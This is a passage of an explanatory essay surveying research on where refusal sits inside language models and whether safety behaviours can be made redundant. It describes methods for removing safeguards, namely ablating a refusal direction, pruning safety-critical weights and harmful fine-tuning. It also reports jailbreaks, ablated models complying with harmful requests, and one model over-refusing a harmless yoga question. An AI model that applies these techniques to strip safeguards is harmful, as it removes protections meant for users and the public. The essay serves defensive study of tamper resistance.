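# Should safety behaviors in a language model be bottlenecked or redundant?

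## Two design goals and the vocabulary for them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Its developer first trains it on a large amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Both rounds of training adjust the same set of numbers. Nobody chooses by hand which numbers will encode grammar, which will encode virology, and which will make the model refuse a request for help with a weapon.

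A *safety disposition* is a trained tendency to behave safely. Refusal of harmful requests is the one researchers have studied most. Developers want safety dispositions to be hard to remove, even for someone who has a complete copy of the network. A *dangerous capability* is knowledge or skill that could help someone do serious harm, such as parts of virology or cyberattack technique. Developers want to be able to remove these capabilities without damaging the model's other abilities. A function should be harder to remove if it is spread across the network than if it is confined to one place, so the two goals seem to call for opposite designs, and it is not obvious that one model can satisfy both.

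### Inside the network

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe them in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Weights stay fixed while people use the model. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes anew from each prompt as it produces an answer.

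The computation runs through a stack of *layers*, each of which takes the previous layer's activations and adds to them. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. *Neurons* are units that each compute a single number from their inputs. Some models use *mixture-of-experts* layers, which divide the neurons into groups and send each *token* (a word or piece of a word) through only a few groups.

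A component can be any of these parts, or a direction, which is a pattern across many activations at once. One such direction is the refusal direction, whose removal suppresses refusal in many current models. *Ablation* means switching off a component to see what depends on it.

### The developer and the attacker

The developer trains the model and can inspect or change any part of it before release. After release, the attacker has the weights and can work unsupervised, making as many attempts as time and hardware allow, and the developer can no longer intervene.

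An attacker does not have that position with most models in commercial use. With a hosted model, outsiders send text to the developer's servers and receive text back. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the host runs the training and keeps the weights. Anyone may download an open-weight model. Stealing a hosted model's weights would have the same effect as releasing them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

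The difference matters most when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that it was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also point out that users can trivially disable the filters that hosts use to screen requests and answers, which leaves only the protection in the weights themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore requires any safeguard added after the initial training to survive adversarial fine-tuning. The issue affects strong models too, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus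 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier.

### Four ways a safeguard can fail

An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is a request worded so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the weights, and it works against both hosted and open-weight models. In ablation, the attacker finds the component on which refusal depends and switches it off, which requires access to the model's internals.

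Harmful fine-tuning trains the released model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that a hundred such examples or fewer largely undid the safety training of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers had used thousands or millions of data points for that training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and fine-tuning on them through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The altered models also complied with harmful requests quite unlike those in the examples.

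Innocent fine-tuning weakens safeguards even without an attacker. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines this case as training on data that contain neither harmful content nor demonstrations of refusal. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-following datasets weakened safety, though less than harmful ones did. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training two newer models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also weakened safety less than training on harmful data did.

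Nobody has yet found a way to prevent attacks through a model's weights and activations. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reducing the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Most of the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, but preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

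A defense that works against one of these failures may do nothing against another. Hossain and colleagues report that after benign fine-tuning, one defended version of Llama 3 had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that two defenses against dangerous biology knowledge have nearly opposite weaknesses. Circuit breaking scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. It kept the model from answering biology questions even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text rapidly undid it. Filtering dangerous documents out of the original training data produced models that withstood long adversarial fine-tuning, but those models easily found the answer when given the passage. No defense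 or combination of defenses in the study withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage at once.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that models' resilience to many attacks varies along only a few underlying dimensions, and that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of prompt attacks left out of the comparison. So the four failures are at least partly related. But a correlation across many models and defenses doesn't rule out a specific weakness in one defense, and a developer needs to know about that weakness before releasing a model.

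### Three layouts in a network of three components

A tiny hypothetical network has three components, A, B and C. It answers ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones, and it refuses whenever at least one component sends a refusal signal.

If only A sends the signal, while B and C do the ordinary work, refusal is *bottlenecked*. An attacker who deletes A gets a model that answers everything and otherwise works as well as before.

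Now suppose that each component also has a small separate part that recognizes dangerous requests and sends the signal by itself. Refusal is then *redundant*. Deleting the part in A has no visible effect because B and C still send the signal, so the attacker has to find and delete all three parts to stop the model from refusing.

Finally, suppose that A sends the signal using the same machinery it uses to interpret any request. Refusal is then *entangled* with general ability. Deleting A stops the refusals, but the model can no longer interpret its instructions, so the attacker gains very little. Entanglement is separate from the other two properties, and refusal in this example is both entangled and bottlenecked.

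Redundancy has a catch that safety engineers know well. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes it from independence. Two barriers are redundant if either can do the job. They are independent only if the failure of one does not substantially raise the chance that the other fails too. The probability that both fail is roughly

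$$P_{\text{fail}} \simeq q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the barriers' separate chances of failing and $q_{cc}$ is the chance of a common cause that defeats both. If each barrier fails one time in ten and they share no cause, both fail one time in a hundred. Add a common cause with a probability of 5% and the figure rises to about 6%, nearly all of it due to the shared cause.

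In the toy network, a common cause would be an earlier signal meaning "this request is dangerous" on which A, B and C all rely. Deleting that signal would disable all three refusal mechanisms. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that refusal involves several internal features, but ablating a single direction was enough to disable it in the four models they tested, so any redundancy in those models did not protect refusal.

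The formula in the toy example applies to accidental failures. An attacker can look for a common cause of failure or delete the components one after another. Redundancy makes this more work for the attacker, but we can no longer simply multiply small probabilities. Fine-tuning shifts many weights at once without deleting anything, and could weaken A, B and C in a single run. We can predict fairly directly from the layouts what ablation will do, but we need experiments to learn what fine-tuning will do to each of them.

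### The same layouts for a dangerous capability

Replace refusal with knowledge of dangerous virology, and let the developer do the deleting, before release. Every verdict turns over.

| Layout | Attacker deletes A to remove refusal | Developer deletes A to remove virology |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecked | Refusal is gone and the model still works: bad for safety | The knowledge is gone and the model still works: good for safety |
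| Redundant | B and C still refuse: good for safety | B and C still hold the knowledge: bad for safety |
| Entangled | Refusal is gone, but so is general ability: poor result for the attacker | The knowledge is gone, but so is useful biology: poor result for the developer |

This is the conflict between the two goals, but it is less absolute than it looks in the table. Bottlenecked, redundant and entangled describe individual behaviors, not whole networks, so the definitions allow A and B to each carry refusal while C alone carries virology. This is hard to achieve in practice because ordinary training gives the developer no direct control over the arrangement, and a technique that confines or spreads one function may do the same to neighboring functions.

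Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the usual reason for removing knowledge from a model that already has robust refusals: refusal training and screening leave the knowledge in place, where a determined attacker may still reach it. This motivates work on removable modules, which each hold one category of knowledge. Anthropic also concedes that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Cybersecurity is a likely example, because people need the same knowledge to find a software flaw whether they plan to repair it or exploit it.

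### How researchers measure the results

*Attack success rate* is the standard measure of whether a safeguard held. Over a set $H$ of harmful requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } H \text{ that draw a response the judge marks unsafe}}{\text{number of requests in } H},$$

and lower is safer. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can swamp everything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored an attack that translates requests into less common languages. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that also rated whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 4, or 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes from one model merely translated the request back into English.

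An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each try has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, then the chance that at least one of 90 tries succeeds is about 60%, with no improvement in the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that two rates are comparable only when they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measure of its quantity. In practice, a gap between two models in one experiment is much better evidence than a gap between figures from different papers.

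The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The published version has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. They cover precursors and neighbors of hazardous information, so that the test does not teach the hazardous information itself. Guessing yields 25%, so successful removal should bring a model's score close to that. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They do not take a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

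The test is also easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they switched to a subset of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone, and to a second format that never shows the model the choices side by side.

Removing dangerous knowledge is no use if the model loses everything else too, so researchers pair WMDP with general benchmarks. The most common is MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. O'Brien and colleagues report MMLU scores for high-school and college biology separately from scores for the 53 subjects with no close connection to the removed material. If biology scores fall while history scores hold steady, the removal has also damaged harmless knowledge related to its target, which is a sign of entanglement.

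General benchmarks also help researchers avoid overestimating how dangerous an attack is. Hossain and colleagues tuned one attack on Qwen3-8B only for harmfulness, and the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. The attacked model complies with dangerous requests but may be too damaged to help anyone carry them out.

*Relearning* tests whether removed knowledge stays removed. Researchers fine-tune the model on text about the forbidden subject and record how much training the score takes to recover, counted in tokens or in steps (a step is one update of the weights). The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens, whereas earlier defenses had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Tokens and steps are not interchangeable, because the number of tokens in a step depends on the experimenter's settings.

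Defenders' own figures also warrant some skepticism. Hossain and colleagues, citing the review by Casper and colleagues, observe that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses withstand several hundred. Casper and colleagues add that any model's safeguards will fail with enough data and training. *Tamper resistance* is therefore a matter of how much data, computing time and skill an attacker needs.

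## Where refusal sits in current models

Researchers look for refusal in a trained model mostly by removing parts of the network and checking what stops working. Two results from 2024 suggested that refusal is bottlenecked, with one tracing it to a single direction in the activations and the other to about 3% of the weights. Later studies found many such directions and had trouble finding the same weights again. These findings seem to conflict, but they can be reconciled by distinguishing copies of a signal from independent sources of it.

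### One direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For every token, each layer of a model holds a list of thousands of activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged the points for the harmful instructions, averaged the points for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

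$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ is the harmless set, and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the vector of activations that instruction $t$ produces at one layer and one token position. The result is a vector that points from the average activations for harmless instructions to the average for harmful ones. Each layer and position gives a different vector, so they compared these vectors on a separate set of instructions and kept the most effective one. They only tried positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer.

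A direction of this kind shows only that the two groups of activations differ. To test whether refusal depends on the difference, Arditi and colleagues ran two causal experiments. In the first, they gave the models 100 harmful instructions and removed the direction by setting the activations' component along $\mathbf{r}$ to zero at every layer and position. The models normally refused nearly all of these instructions, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the second, they added $\mathbf{r}$ at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models started refusing those. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The first experiment indicates that refusal depends on the direction, and the second that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal.

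Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, where scores dropped consistently (from 61.8 to 59.5 for Llama 3 70B). Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse. In the toy network's terms, refusal in these models looks bottlenecked and only slightly entangled.

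One result in the same paper fits this picture less well. Many models run with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's request. On 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B without its refusal direction had an attack success rate of 79.9% with no system prompt and 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap. The gap suggests that instructions in the prompt can produce refusals that don't depend entirely on the direction, but someone who holds the weights can avoid those refusals by leaving out the system prompt.

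Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger". In later experiments summarized in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction from the instruction's tokens and a separate refusal direction from the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Refusal therefore seems to need at least two steps, detecting harm and turning that into a refusal, and an attack can succeed by disrupting only the second.

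### Three percent of the weights

A direction in the activations doesn't tell us which weights produce it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights directly, in the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2. They scored every weight $w$ by

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|,$$

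where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model assigns a high probability to a given response, and the average runs over a set of prompts and responses. The score estimates how much the model's hold on those responses would change if $w$ were zero.

They computed the score twice, first on harmful requests paired with refusals and then on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. A weight that matters for refusal may also matter for writing grammatical sentences, so they took the set difference

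$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{utility}}(p),$$

which contains the weights in the top $q$% for safety that are not in the top $p$% for utility. Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model.

"Utility largely kept" slightly overstates that result. The six tests offer two or four choices per question, so guessing would score about 0.375 on average. A model that falls from 0.58 to 0.50 has therefore lost roughly two fifths of its margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues also used the weakest kind of judge, counting an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked standard refusal phrases.

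A second version of the experiment is more convincing. A weight matrix is a sum of simple components, called ranks. Wei and colleagues removed the ranks that mattered for safety, after subtracting their overlap with the ranks that mattered for utility. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, was enough to compromise the model's safety. In one setting, attacks succeeded 71% of the time in ordinary use and more than 90% of the time under two kinds of adversarial prompting or sampling, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

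Wei and colleagues had to exclude weights that also matter for utility in order to remove safety without damaging the model's general ability. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores and ignored utility, the model lost all its safety, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank for safety lowered accuracy to 0.38. Refusal in Llama 2 is therefore partly entangled with general ability. This didn't protect it, because some of the weights that refusal depends on do little else, and an attacker can target those and leave the shared ones alone. Entanglement only helps if every part essential to refusal is also a part that the attacker wants to keep.

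### Other data, other weights

If a model has a fixed safety region, a search should find roughly the same weights whichever harmful requests it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked this for four published search methods, including the one from Wei and colleagues in two versions. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful requests and measured the overlap of the ten resulting regions $S_0, \dots, S_9$ as

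$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}.$$

A value of 1 means all ten searches selected the same weights. The researchers then subtracted the weights important for ordinary instructions and measured the overlap again. The ranges below cover three or four models per method and, for the single-weight methods, several cutoffs.

| What the method selects | Overlap across ten datasets | Overlap after subtracting the utility region |
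|---|---|---|
| Single weights, scored by change in loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, scored by change in output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons (whole rows or columns of weights) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in a small add-on used for fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The fourth method selects whole layers and is not in the table. Its first stage finds the rough range of layers where harmful and ordinary requests start to look different, and it gave consistent results. Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which is meant to narrow that range.

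These overlaps are low for something meant to be a fixed part of the model, but they are far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so even an overlap of 0.28 implies a shared core plus a large part that varies with the data. For the single-weight methods, the varying part depends partly on subject matter. When each dataset covered only one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets with more similar content gave more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For the neuron method, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

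The ten-dataset figures may still overstate the overlap, since nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. In one analysis of the neuron method on Llama 3 8B, the utility-subtracted overlap fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was from that source, and by 23.7% when it was the one from outside.

Overlap also measures which weights two sets share, not what those weights do. Two sets could share few weights and still each disable refusal when removed, just as cutting a wire in either of two places breaks the circuit. Li, Su and colleagues present their result as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are, and don't dispute that removing a region can work in the setting where its discoverers tested it. One explanation they offer is functional compensation, in which other neurons take over when the region is altered. They didn't test this, but it deserves its own experiment because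 it would help defenders if true.

### Safety directions that serve everything else

Some defenses against fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a model's weights along a recognizable set of directions, a *subspace*, which later training could then avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and picked out the directions along which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new change that lay in those directions.

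The same share of the changes from harmful training and from mathematics training fell inside the subspace, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful change. In both cases, the part inside the subspace had an unusually strong effect. With half of the possible directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.25 on mathematics, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for two random choices of directions. Its harmfulness after harmful training was 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.34 and 3.37 for random choices. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are generally sensitive, meaning that any training has large effects along them.

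The symmetry is weaker in Llama 2 7B, where harmfulness reached 2.61 with the alignment directions and 2.09 or 2.15 with the random ones, while the mathematics score was 0.26 compared with 0.25. The alignment directions in this model seem to have some extra connection to safety, but much less than a subspace-based defense would need.

Two further tests had similar results. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, filtering out the alignment directions reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. In a direct comparison of the aligned models' weight changes, those from harmful and useful training overlapped most. If there were a safety subspace, we would expect the greatest overlap to be between harmful training and the reversal of alignment.

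Ponkshe and colleagues also found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to activations from mathematics problems. This is weaker evidence against a refusal direction than it may seem. The comparison covers the dominant patterns in the activations, and one direction among thousands could control refusal while barely affecting those patterns.

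Their own reconciliation of their findings with those of Arditi and colleagues seems right. In one fixed model, refusal is very sensitive to certain directions, but it doesn't follow that these directions concern only safety or that they will stay the same when the weights change. This sensitivity is enough for an attacker, who works on one fixed model, but many defenses need the directions to be specific to safety or stable across weight changes.

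### Cones of refusal directions

The word "single" in the 2024 result has fared worse than the causal tests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They adjusted a direction until removing it let harmful requests through, adding it caused refusals, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. Then they looked for whole families of directions with these properties, in the form of a *concept cone*:

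$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

The $\mathbf{b}_i$ are $N$ orthogonal directions, and the cone contains every combination of them with non-negative coefficients. For $N=2$ it is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Attack success for the least effective directions in a cone declined as $N$ grew. Among the Qwen models, which ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activation vectors have more dimensions (5,120 in the largest, 1,536 in the smallest) and so more room for separate directions.

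The tests show that removing a direction from a five-dimensional cone suppresses refusal. If the five dimensions were backup mechanisms, refusal would survive the removal. The cone instead gives an attacker more directions to target.

Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent either. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers, because the network's computations mix the two. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, *representational independence*, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this condition, though each new one had less effect than the last.

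In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions at once raised the attack success rate step by step, with diminishing returns after four. Refusal is therefore partly spread across them, and an attacker who finds only one gets a partial result. But removing the original mean-difference direction alone raised the success rate at least as much as removing the first three independent directions together, so a single direction still affects most of the mechanism.

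The search was biased toward known mechanisms. The harmful answers it used as targets came from the same models with the mean-difference direction removed, and Wollschläger and colleagues note that shared targets may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture for different kinds of refusal. It computed separate directions for 11 categories, including refusals based on safety, lack of ability, and unclear requests. The directions differed, though those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering with any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and several refusal components remained after ablation. The paper attributes these results to a shared core of features plus others specific to each category, which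 mostly affect the style of the refusal.

### Copies and backups

Finding refusal represented in many places in a model does not show how many of those places can fail before the model stops refusing, because each representation may depend on the one before it. Similarly, if ten clerks each copy a memo from the previous clerk, the office ends up with ten copies, but any one absent clerk can stop the memo from going further.

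Call every component that holds the refusal signal a carrier, and let $R(S)$ be the model's refusal rate on harmful requests when only the carriers in the set $S$ still work. Refusal is *functionally redundant* if each carrier suffices alone, so that

$$R(\{c_i\}) \approx R(\{c_1, \dots, c_n\}) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Duplication is a weaker condition than functional redundancy. It requires only that an observer can read the signal from each $c_i$, which measurements alone can show. To show functional redundancy, an experimenter has to disable every carrier but one and check that the model still refuses.

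Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. However, removing the heads with the best classifiers isolated safety poorly, with a lower attack success rate than the set-difference method at the same level of general accuracy. Many heads carry information about harmfulness, but that doesn't show that refusal depends on those heads, or that any of them could sustain refusal alone.

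A small 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, comes closer to the decisive test. It compared three interventions on 100 harmful requests. Removing one direction, taken from layer 12, throughout the network gave an attack success rate of 97%. Removing each layer's own direction from that layer also gave 97%, and doing so at every layer except layer 12 gave 98%.

By the definition above, the third figure is evidence against refusal being redundant across layers. The attack worked just as well when it left the refusal signal intact at layer 12, the most influential layer, so layer 12 did not suffice alone. This is probably because later layers have to pass on what layer 12 adds, and the attack erased the signal again at each of them. The experiment covered one model, used a list of keywords to detect refusals, and did not check whether the model kept its general abilities. It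 also left only layer 12 intact, so some other layer might have done better.

Refusal leaves traces in many layers, heads and weights, so different searches find different regions, and an attacker can intervene in many places. These traces seem to lie mostly along one chain, so disrupting it at one point is usually enough to disable refusal. This would explain most of the apparent contradiction between finding refusal in many places and removing it with one ablation. Coalson and Hong's single-ablation result is what one would expect from such a chain, and it led them to train additional refusal directions into the model. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B are the best evidence of more than a single chain, but they aren't functionally redundant. Removing them one by one gradually weakened refusal, while true backups would have preserved it until the last one was removed.

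### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models could in principle confine refusal to a few of their experts, which are groups of neurons. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. A refusal direction taken from a whole layer's output worked about as well as it does in ordinary models. Subtracting it from GPT-OSS 20B with no system prompt raised the attack success rate from 10% to 94%, and the rate reached at least 66% for every model and system prompt tested.

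Directions from the output of a single expert achieved 78% of the whole-layer effect on average when the search could choose the best layer and token position, and 54% at the position that worked best for the whole layer. Results varied widely. With the safety-related system prompts, Mixtral's figure at that position was 9% or 1%. This resembles the system-prompt effect in Llama 2. Marbut and colleagues suggest that learned refusal sits mainly in the experts while refusal prompted by instructions travels through attention, but they did not isolate attention to test this.

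Earlier work had labeled some experts "safety experts" because harmful prompts activate them more often. But how often harmful prompts activated an expert poorly predicted which directions would suppress refusal, and the safety experts clearly beat a random selection only in GPT-OSS. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is unevenly distributed across the network. Their interventions subtract a direction and leave the experts running, so they show that an expert's output contains a usable refusal signal, but not that refusal would stop without that expert.

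### Reasoning models

In reasoning models, refusal also depends partly on the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt, and then generated five answers from each chain. In all four models, fixing the chain greatly reduced the variation in whether the model complied, which would not happen if the outcome were settled before the reasoning began. For some prompts, one chain always led to refusal and another always led to compliance.

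In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's outputs), the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model complied, at least on prompts where the outcome varied. For one prompt, two openings with almost the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. That model was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, unlike the distilled models, but it is also larger, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

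Yamaguchi and colleagues then removed refusal directions from these models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value. Refusal in reasoning models may therefore be more entangled with general ability. Or averaging over long and varied reasoning may give a less precise direction, in which case a better search would do less damage.

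The description "less reliable" may partly reflect the method used, since Marbut and colleagues reached 94% on GPT-OSS 20B, which both teams tested. The two teams intervened in different ways and their judges scored different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) gives a more specific explanation, that refusal in reasoning models depends on two signals. One appears at fixed marker tokens, such as those that end the instruction or the reasoning, and steering with that signal alone produced compliance in only 39 to 43% of cases. An attacker who treats a reasoning model like an ordinary chat model would therefore miss part of the mechanism. This result does not show whether either signal could sustain refusal alone, which is the question that matters for functional redundancy.

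A second signal doesn't necessarily make refusal more robust. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used simple classifiers to track the refusal signal through the reasoning of several partly aligned models. The signal persisted early in the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the chain of thought. Because of this drop, the model may still comply even when hundreds of earlier tokens carry the signal.

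### Size

There is little evidence on large models. The largest in any of these experiments is the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Arditi and colleagues tested in 2024, and the work on cones, overlap, subspaces and reasoning mostly used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. In the 2024 tests, the single direction worked in both large and small models. The cones grew with model size, so larger models have more directions that suppress refusal, but they may also have more room for independent mechanisms. Marbut and colleagues included GPT-OSS 20B, the closest any of these studies came to a frontier system, because they expect it to share important alignment properties with OpenAI's hosted models.

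## The case for several independent safety pathways

An attacker can usually disable refusal in current models by disabling one step in the process that produces it. Several research groups have proposed giving a model several pathways to refusal, so that it still refuses if any one of them fails. Their methods make refusal much harder to remove. It is less clear that the resulting pathways are independent, and most of the benefit depends on their independence.

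### No single point of failure

Coalson and Hong borrow the idea of a *fail-closed* system from conventional engineering, where designers make sure that a system denies access when part of it fails. They describe current language models as *fail-open*, because suppressing one internal feature makes them comply instead of refusing. They want refusal to "remain effective even under partial failures via redundant, independent causal pathways."

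*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case about neurons. Earlier defenses strengthened or protected the neurons that carry refusal, which the paper calls "static fortification." However well a developer trains those neurons, an attacker with the weights can still find them and set them to zero. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) argues that jailbreaks and neuron deletion both work because a small share of the neurons holds most of the safety-relevant information.

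There is direct evidence that prompt attacks exploit the same weak point as ablation. Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of jailbreak all lowered the activity of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. They then tested causation with FlipAttack, a jailbreak that scrambles the word order of a request and asks the model to restore it. On a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training, FlipAttack weakened the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82% of requests. When the researchers restored the direction while the model wrote its answers, the attack never succeeded. Using a random vector of the same size instead left the success rate at 80%. So a more redundant layout could help hosted models too, even though their users can't access the weights.

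Some newer models are already less fragile. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was not enough to suppress refusal in Qwen 3 models with 8 billion or more parameters. For Qwen 3 8B, attack success passed 50% only after at least three directions were removed, and other ways of choosing the single direction did no better. Size alone doesn't seem to explain this, since removing one direction was enough in the much larger Qwen model that Arditi and colleagues tested.

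### What independence is worth

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. A model has three refusal pathways, and an attack disables each with probability 0.3. If the pathways fail independently, the attack disables all three with probability

$$0.3^3 = 0.027.$$

Now add a common cause that disables all three pathways one time in ten. The probability that they all fail becomes

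$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.027 \approx 0.124.$$

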